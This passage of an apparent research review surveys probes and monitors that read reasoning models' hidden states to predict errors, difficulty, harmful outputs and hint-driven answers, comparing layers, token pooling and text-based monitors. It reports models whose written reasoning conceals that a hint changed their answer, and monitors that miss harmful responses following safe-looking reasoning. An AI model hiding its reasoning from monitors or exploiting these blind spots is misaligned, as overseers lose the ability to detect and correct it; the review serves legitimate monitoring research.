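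| Layer of 36 | Next option mentioned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 23.0 | 62.8 |
| 31 | 17.3 | 57.6 |

The final-answer probe at layer 22 was 40.2 points above its baseline even before the model had referred to any option by its letter, so it can't have been just detecting a letter already stated in the reasoning. This supports the original interpretation of *Reasoning Theater* for recall questions, at least in this model.

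The first and third experiments differed in task, model, probe and choice of tokens. Han and colleagues tried to find out which difference mattered, but their next-mention probes did not train reliably on the puzzles under the new protocol. They rightly don't treat this failure as evidence that the information is missing, and the same caution applies to the layers where probes failed in the 14-billion-parameter model.

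On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the right answer only 11.5% of the time. An answer probe can therefore predict the model's answer very well without indicating when that answer is wrong.

### Early signs of a right answer

Long chains of thought often state several answers before the last one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each chain into chunks that end in an answer, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained a small probe to detect errors from the final layer's state at the end of each chunk.

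In a model based on Llama 8B, the probe was right about 65% of the time a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% at the halfway point, 74% just before the end and 79% at the end. Stopping the chain of thought once the probe was confident enough saved up to 24% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

The probe was less reliable on harder problems. After training on the competition problems in MATH, it had an AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.03 on new problems from the same set. On the harder AIME problems, its AUROC was 0.76 and its calibration error was 0.28. A probe trained on AIME had an AUROC of 0.80, so the move from MATH to AIME hurt the first probe's ranking much less than its calibration. Zhang and colleagues read only the final layer, so their results don't show whether a middle layer would have transferred better.

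Correctness sometimes seems readable much earlier. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems. After four reasoning tokens, a linear probe on the final layer's states predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. The best baseline, which used next-token entropy and length, reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

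The balanced sample doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a problem's group alone predicts success with an AUROC of about 0.77. Within the groups, the probe predicted success less well on hard problems, where its AUROC rose from 0.72 after four tokens to 0.76 after 32, than on easy ones, where it rose from 0.77 to 0.84. Each group still contained easier and harder problems, so difficulty may explain part of these results too.

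Some of the errors may also be unfinished answers. David stopped generation at 512 tokens, when 566 of the 1,500 solutions still contained reasoning. About 620 of the solutions were marked wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows that such a limit can matter a lot. Its model got 60.6% of its answers to grade-school maths problems right with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that the marking program could read were right.

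### The same problem, many attempts

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why comparing attempts at the same problem is a better test, by splitting AUROC into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. If this share is 5%, and a probe scores 0.5 on those pairs and 0.87 on the rest, its overall AUROC is 0.85, even though it does no better than chance at separating right from wrong attempts at the same problem. When a study has only one attempt per problem, as David's did, $\lambda$ is zero, so the result can't show whether the probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

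Bulut closely reproduced David's probe on public data in which the 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. After four tokens, the probe's overall AUROC was 0.849, almost the same as David's. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, it was 0.496, no better than guessing. Predicting each attempt's result from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem gave an overall AUROC of 0.981 without reading any hidden states.

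The overall AUROC also fell to about 0.55 from token 32 onwards. Bulut's explanation is that the first few tokens' states still reflect the prompt, including the problem's difficulty, but that this fades as the model writes. The difficulty signal may persist in parts of the network, though. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tested a grid of layers and positions on programming-contest problems. With the effect of length removed, linear probes at the best layer and position explained 22% to 37% of the variation in difficulty in the reasoning models.

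Bulut also trained a probe to compare attempts at the same problem. It performed at chance after four tokens and reached an AUROC of only 0.556 after 32. A separate check found strong early signals in just three problems, all of which the model rarely got wrong. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. Only a few failures are therefore detectable almost immediately, perhaps because the model answers without properly reasoning in those cases.

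These results concern the start of the reasoning and, as in David's study, the final layer. A signal may be stronger in other layers or later in the text. Furuya and Tanimura measured how far a reasoning model's hidden states move from one token to the next. They found that this distance differed most between right and wrong runs near the end, across a broad range of higher layers. But they averaged over different questions, so difficulty could also contribute to this pattern.

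### Whether the reasoning will end

In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave the same 7-billion-parameter model 200 AIME problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its reasoning on 62% of them. Its answer was right 90.3% of the time when it finished and 6.6% of the time when it didn't, so predicting whether a chain of thought will finish is nearly the same as predicting whether its answer will be right.

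The researchers trained a linear probe at each of the 28 layers on the state at token 150. AUROC was 0.536 at the first layer tested, peaked at 0.608 at layer 20 (relative depth 0.71), and fell to 0.541 at the last. Other kinds of probe often work well in the range that includes layer 20, but this sweep is weak evidence for a peak there, because the AUROC at layer 20 varied by ±0.080 between test folds and layer 21 scored 0.606.

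The scoring method also makes weak probes look better than they are. Oladri and colleagues subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so 0.45 became 0.55. With this sample, probes that had learned nothing would average about 0.53 if the researchers flipped the score after averaging the five test folds, and about 0.58 if they flipped each fold's score before averaging. Choosing the best of 28 layers raises the expected score further.

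Even if the signal is real, it adds little. At layer 16, across nine positions from token 50 to token 300, the probe's AUROC averaged only 0.035 higher than that of a baseline using entropy and repetition in the text, and the difference was not statistically significant. The baseline also left out problem difficulty. AIME problems generally get harder from number 1 to number 15, and in an earlier run on the same problems, the correlation between problem number and whether the model finished was 0.431. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if the problem numbers for finished and unfinished chains are normally distributed with equal variance, so problem number alone would probably have beaten the best probe.

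### Models that repeat their layers

Looped models offer another way to study depth. Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token before predicting the next one. Layer 8 therefore produces four states per token, one in each loop.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* first tested whether this model's early reasoning predicts a right answer. It used synthetic logic questions and kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion within 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states from several late layers and all four loops had an AUROC of 0.758. The probability of the written tokens gave only 0.515, but a separate language model that had learned to predict correctness from the same visible text reached 0.770. The probe therefore had no advantage over a good reader of the text on this measure. (The text reader's score was less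 stable. It fell to 0.523 when the study marked the first answer given instead of the last.)

A second set of harder questions allowed a better control for difficulty. A baseline using token probabilities and six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, gave an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states alone gave 0.683. Combining them with the baseline's inputs gave 0.734, but the gain of 0.053 over the baseline was not statistically significant.

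Using the hidden states, the probe scored the right attempt above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs of attempts at the same question. A simple classifier based only on the words in the prompt and the first 48 tokens did so in 75%. Both may have detected how soon an attempt would state its answer. In a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt would state its answer first, but only 52% of the time otherwise. On grade-school maths, it was right in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

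The comparison between loops used a different task, in which a probe had to pick the best of several finished answers. Guessing would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probe succeeded 40% of the time in the first loop, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, where it was about as accurate as probes on the last layers in the final loop. The 40% overstates what was readable in the first loop, because a control probe trained on shuffled labels scored only six points lower.

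The amount of processing seems to matter more than the layer's number. The probe's accuracy was 42% at layer 24 in the first loop, lower than at layer 8 in the second. If we count every pass through a layer as a step, layer 8 has relative depths of 0.04, 0.29 and 0.54 in the first three loops, so the probe's accuracy approached its maximum at about half of the total depth. Correctness probes in many ordinary models show a similar pattern.

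The probe's direction changed little between loops. A probe trained in the last loop and applied to the first did about as well as one trained in the first, losing about five points at layer 8 and almost none at layers 16 and 24. The first loop therefore seems to contain the same signal in a weaker form. In this model, a monitor could use one probe for several loops, but its scores would be much better in the later loops.

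## Whether a monitor should change the layer it reads

So far there is little reason to build a monitor that estimates how hard a question is and then reads the layer that best predicts errors at that difficulty. Studies have not clearly shown that the best layer changes with difficulty, and other layers often score almost as well. A monitor can also read many layers at once with little extra computation. The choice of tokens and training data matters more than the choice of layer.

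### Four designs

The table compares four monitors for Llama-3.1-8B. It assumes linear probes, each with 4,096 weights and a constant.

| Design | What it stores | What it computes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layer | 1 probe (4,097 numbers) | 1 weighted sum | The layer may suit the training data but not new inputs |
| A fixed band of five layers | 5 probes (20,485 numbers) | 5 weighted sums and their average | Neighbouring probes make similar mistakes |
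| Learned weights over all layers | 32 probes and 33 further numbers (131,137 in all) | 32 weighted sums and their combination | The weights may fit the training data too closely |
| A layer chosen per input | 2 correctness probes, 1 difficulty probe (12,291 numbers) and calibration settings | 1 difficulty estimate, then 1 correctness score | A wrong estimate selects the wrong probe, and the two probes' scores may not be comparable |

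Computation hardly matters when choosing which layers a monitor reads, because the monitored model has to run all its layers anyway to write its answer. That takes roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, and even 32 linear probes add almost nothing to it. An early-exit system, however, has to run every extra layer it reads.

Researchers have tested the first three designs, but apparently not the fourth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one fixed layer, the earliest of 32 with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* uses a band of two, layers 23 and 24, in two Qwen3 models with 36 layers each. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, learn a weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer they use:

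$$p_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, s_{\ell,t} + c\Big)$$

Here $s_{\ell,t}$ is the score of layer $\ell$'s probe after $t$ tokens, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The sum includes every second layer, starting at layer 9 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and at layer 37 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. The combination reportedly matches or slightly beats single-layer probes, so its main benefit is avoiding a search for the best layer.

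The learned weights are the same for every input, but the weighted sum can still adapt a little to each question. If layer 27's probe gives strong scores on hard questions while layer 18's stays near zero, the sum depends mostly on layer 27 for those questions, and the monitor doesn't need to estimate difficulty.

### How far the best layer moves

Choosing a layer for each input helps only if the best layer varies with task difficulty, the monitor can estimate that difficulty in time, and the gains from right choices outweigh the losses from wrong ones.

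There is little evidence that the best layer for predicting errors changes with task difficulty. An answer can become readable several layers later when a capable model has to combine new facts without writing out the steps. But the sweeps of easy and hard science questions could not show a later peak for hard ones. In reasoning models, answers to harder questions mostly became readable later in the text, not in deeper layers.

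Even if the peak moves, a monitor may lose little by reading a fixed layer. In a layer-by-layer test by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, the AUROC for detecting harmful responses rose from 0.64 at layer 0 to 0.94 at layer 8, then stayed between 0.936 and 0.952 up to layer 24. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar plateau for correctness in the middle of the network. For each model, it took the 40 probe configurations that did about equally well on trivia questions, checked their calibration on other benchmarks, and concluded that the exact choice of configuration matters little.

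Even if uncertainty is about equally readable at every layer on average, it could be most readable at one layer for easy inputs and at another for hard ones. Only sweeping the layers separately for easy and hard inputs could rule this out.

### Estimating difficulty in time

The best time to estimate difficulty is at the end of the prompt, before the model starts writing. If the monitor later revises its estimate and switches layers, it also needs the earlier tokens' states from the new layer, so it has to store states or running summaries for every layer it might choose.

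How well a probe can predict correctness from the prompt depends on the model. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write ten programs for each coding problem and ran tests to see which were correct. They then trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, which all ten programs for a problem share, to predict whether a program would pass. Its AUROC was 0.891 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 0.720 for GPT-OSS-20B. When they trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another, the AUROCs fell to 0.755 and 0.669.

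If a difficulty estimate separated easy from hard problems as well as this probe separated passing from failing programs, the best cut-off would sort 81% of problems correctly for Qwen3-Coder and 66% for GPT-OSS, or 69% and 62% in a new language. These rough figures assume equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and scores that follow bell curves of equal width. The true figures could be higher, since luck affects whether a single program passes.

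A difficulty estimate this good is itself a useful warning of errors. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe given only the problem predicted success almost as well as one that read the model's state at the last token of the finished program (0.891 compared with 0.895). Adding the estimate to a monitor's score would probably help more than using it to select a layer.

### When choosing pays

Suppose two probes have these AUROCs (the numbers are invented):

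| Inputs | Layer 18 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Hard | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Average, with equal shares | 0.765 | 0.78 |

If the monitor can use only one layer, it should use layer 27. If it instead picks the better layer for each input with probability $r$, its average is

$$\frac{0.85r + 0.82(1-r)}{2} + \frac{0.74r + 0.68(1-r)}{2} = 0.75 + 0.045r$$

This exceeds 0.78 only if $r$ is above two thirds. The threshold is higher than one half because using layer 18 gains 0.03 on an easy input but loses 0.06 on a hard one. Even perfect choices would raise the average only to 0.795.

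The rough estimates for the coding models suggest that choosing the layer would gain 0.006 for Qwen3-Coder and lose slightly for GPT-OSS. In a new programming language, the gain for Qwen3-Coder would shrink to 0.001. The result also depends on the mix of inputs. If 80% were hard, the monitor would have to choose correctly 89% of the time to do better than always reading layer 27.

The formula is also too simple. It averages the AUROCs within the easy and hard groups, but AUROC compares pairs of answers, so a single input has no AUROC. Once the monitor uses both layers, the two scores in some pairs come from different probes. Some pairs may also combine an easy question with a hard one, and the within-group averages ignore those pairs.

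A given score therefore has to correspond to the same accuracy at every layer before the layers can share a threshold. Suppose layer 18's probe gives 0.9 to answers that are right 80% of the time, while layer 27's gives 0.7 to equally reliable answers. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor would accept the first group and flag the second. Developers can correct this by calibrating each probe on labelled examples, but the examples need to include cases where the monitor picks the wrong layer, since those will also occur in use.

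A monitor can avoid choosing a layer by averaging the two probes. If the average scored 0.84 on easy inputs and 0.73 on hard ones, its mean would be 0.785, and a monitor that chose a layer would have to choose the better one 78% of the time to match it. Combining layers often yields only small gains in practice, but even perfect choices would gain little in this example.

### What happens on new data

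A probe can fail on new data even when it reads the best layer. Campos and colleagues also asked each model whether its own program was correct, and trained probes to predict whether this verdict was right. The table shows AUROC in the training language, then in a new one. The subspace probe is described below.

| Model and target | Ordinary probe | Model's confidence | Subspace probe |
|---|---|---|---|
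| Qwen3-Coder, program | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.861 → 0.810 |
| Qwen3-Coder, verdict | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.758 → 0.728 |
| GPT-OSS, program | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.696 → 0.691 | 0.846 → 0.666 |
| GPT-OSS, verdict | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.713 → 0.646 |

In three of the four rows, the ordinary probe lost most of its lead over the model's confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its yes-or-no answer. Confidence hardly changed, and it needs no labelled examples.

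The subspace probe reads only six directions in a layer's state. To find them, the researchers copied the part of the state that lies along those directions from one run into another, and adjusted the directions until the second run gave the first run's verdict. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, this probe transferred better to a new language than the ordinary probe did. In 13 of 18 comparisons, subspace probes at most of the layers tested beat the ordinary probe, even when the ordinary probe read the layer that worked best in the new language. A monitor couldn't identify that layer without labels from the new language, and for this target even a perfect choice of layer would usually have helped less than better directions. The advantage didn't appear for GPT-OSS or for predicting whether programs were correct.

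Probes for verdicts transferred even less well from programming contests (LiveCodeBench) to practical tasks (BigCodeBench). The ordinary probe's AUROC for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts fell from 0.699 to 0.480, no better than guessing. Predictions of whether a program was correct transferred better, mainly because the probes recognised problems that the model tends to fail. Among programs for the same problem in a new language, every method's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64. Such a monitor can help decide which problems need testing, but not which of several programs to keep.

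Learned layer weights don't prevent this kind of failure either. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained their monitor on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, to predict whether the response would be harmful. Its AUROC averaged 0.918 over seven models on the WildGuardMix test set and 0.659 on Aegis, another safety dataset. For Gemma-4-12B, it was 0.307 on Aegis, so the monitor mostly ranked harmless responses as more dangerous than harmful ones.

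The researchers raised the average AUROC on Aegis without changing the probe or its layers. They tracked the probe's score through the prompt and reasoning, and gave a second classifier features such as the score's average, final value and number of peaks. Training this classifier on WildGuardMix raised the average AUROC to 0.816, and training it on labelled Aegis examples raised it to 0.897. Some of the gain may come from correcting reversed rankings, since reversing the scores for Gemma-4-12B would raise its AUROC from 0.307 to 0.693.

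The original monitor was worse at predicting maths errors on the easier of two datasets, with an AUROC of 0.31 to 0.76 on grade-school problems and 0.66 to 0.76 on competition problems. For one model, Chrabąszcz and colleagues attribute this partly to the marking program counting answers in the wrong format as errors, a problem that reading a deeper layer wouldn't solve.

### Which tokens to pool

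In a long chain of thought, the choice of tokens can matter much more than the choice of layer. The monitor from Chrabąszcz and colleagues passes each token's state through a small network $\phi_\ell$ and keeps the highest value so far in each position of the output:

$$u_{\ell,t} = \max_{i \le t}\, \phi_\ell(h_{\ell,i})$$

If the outputs for three tokens are (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), the pooled result is (0.7, 0.9). The monitor only has to store this result and update it at each new token.

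Over 28 combinations of model and training data, this method had an average AUROC of 0.925 for predicting harmful responses. Averaging the outputs gave 0.913, and reading only the last token gave 0.720. For comparison, AUROC varied by only about 0.016 between layers 8 and 24 in the layer-by-layer test. The last-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

Using more tokens accounts for only part of the pooling gain. Many of the probes were trained on ready-made texts in a fixed template, whose last token differs from the end of a real chain of thought. Probes trained on the models' own reasoning averaged 0.855 with the last token and 0.960 with maximum pooling. That gain of about 0.10 is roughly half the gain in the overall averages.

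Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, show that the same information can be easier to read at some points in a text than at others. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained probes to recover the option the hint pointed to from single tokens of the reasoning. In one test with Qwen3-8B, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. The other middle layers followed a similar pattern. A monitor that read one token halfway through would therefore miss the hint at any of these layers, but pooling across tokens could preserve the early signal.

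Difficulty may be a better guide to when a monitor should read than to which layer. Boppana and colleagues found that the gap between when the answer became readable and when it appeared in the text was largest on easy recall questions. A monitor could read the same layer throughout and wait until its prediction is confident enough. It would then usually wait longer on hard questions without having to estimate difficulty.

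Waiting also helps predict errors, though the evidence depends on how one measures progress. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that their maths-error classifiers did almost as well after 5% of the reasoning as at the end. But when progress was measured in tokens, performance was still improving at 4,000 tokens, because solution lengths varied sixfold. A live monitor can't identify the 5% point because the reasoning's final length isn't yet known. The early signal may also largely reflect the problem's difficulty, as it did in a comparison of repeated attempts at the same maths problems.

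### Activations against text

Activation monitors can only be worth their extra access if they predict something that text monitors miss. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a limit on how much one source of information can add to another. If an ideal monitor already reads the prompt $X$, reading the chain of thought $Z$ as well can raise its accuracy in predicting a property $Y$ by at most

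$$\delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

Here $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the information, in nats, that the reasoning adds about $Y$ once the prompt is known. If it is 0.005 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. The same argument limits what activations $A$ can add for a monitor that already reads the prompt and the text:

$$\delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; A \mid X, Z)}$$

A model's weights and the text fully determine its activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore concludes that a monitor with the weights would learn nothing from the activations that it couldn't compute from the transcript. A monitor without the weights can learn more from the activations than from the transcript, because activations also carry information about the weights, such as a tendency acquired in fine-tuning.

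Anwar and colleagues identify two ways in which real text monitors fall short of the ideal. They may misjudge what the model will output after its reasoning, or fail to recognise the monitored property in that output. Using the monitored model to read its own text removes the first source of error but not the second. Activations can help with both because they contain the results of computations that an outside reader would have to repeat.

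Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the two kinds of monitor on answers that agreed with a hint. The monitors had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer or the model would have chosen it anyway. Before the chain of thought, a probe on the last layer did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the complete reasoning and answer. After the chain of thought, the probe did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and a smaller one in Llama-3.1-8B.

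The comparison's design favours the probe. It excluded cases whose reasoning explicitly mentioned the hint, which are the easiest for a text monitor. The probe also had thousands of labelled training examples, whereas GPT-5-nano, the text monitor, had only instructions. A larger or trained text monitor might narrow the gap.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) also trained one of their text monitors. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to use hints that always gave the right answer. Their activation monitor reads the answer's tokens and learns how to weight tokens and layers. The table gives AUROC for the version of the model that writes out its reasoning, first on the training dataset and then on a new one.

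| Monitor | Maths | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Activation monitor | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Trained text monitor | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Text monitor with instructions only | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.67 → 0.62 |

In maths, monitoring the text worked nearly as well as monitoring activations because using the hint left a visible contradiction. The final answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 4% of other cases. On everyday questions, the model could write plausible reasons for the hinted option. Replacing the reasoning in the hint-driven cases with reasoning from an unrelated question raised the trained text monitor's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

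The activation monitor was less robust in models that reason in a few hidden states instead of writing out their steps. On new everyday questions, its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.74 in one such model and from 0.78 to 0.53 in another. Learning from the first dataset which layers to use did not prevent these drops.

Activations have a smaller advantage over text for predicting wrong answers. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier using eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's score to those features improved the classifier's predictions, so a monitor can benefit from using both.

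The same study shows that two probes on the same layers can rank errors in opposite ways. It separates near misses, which the model could still have corrected at every step tested, from failures in which one step made recovery almost impossible. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the correctness probe gave 47% of near misses and 81% of one-step failures at least a 50% chance of being right. It scored a random one-step failure above a random near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, trained partly on how often the model recovered from different points in its wrong attempts, did so only 40% of the time. The choice of layer cannot explain this difference, but the labels may not be the only cause, because the probes' training differed in several ways.

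The most useful activation monitor would catch cases where the text looks harmless. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that a monitor reading only the final answer missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint. In another 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint, and the paper suggests that these may require activation monitoring. The monitors tested by Chrabąszcz and colleagues caught only about 40% of harmful responses that followed safe-looking reasoning, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses.
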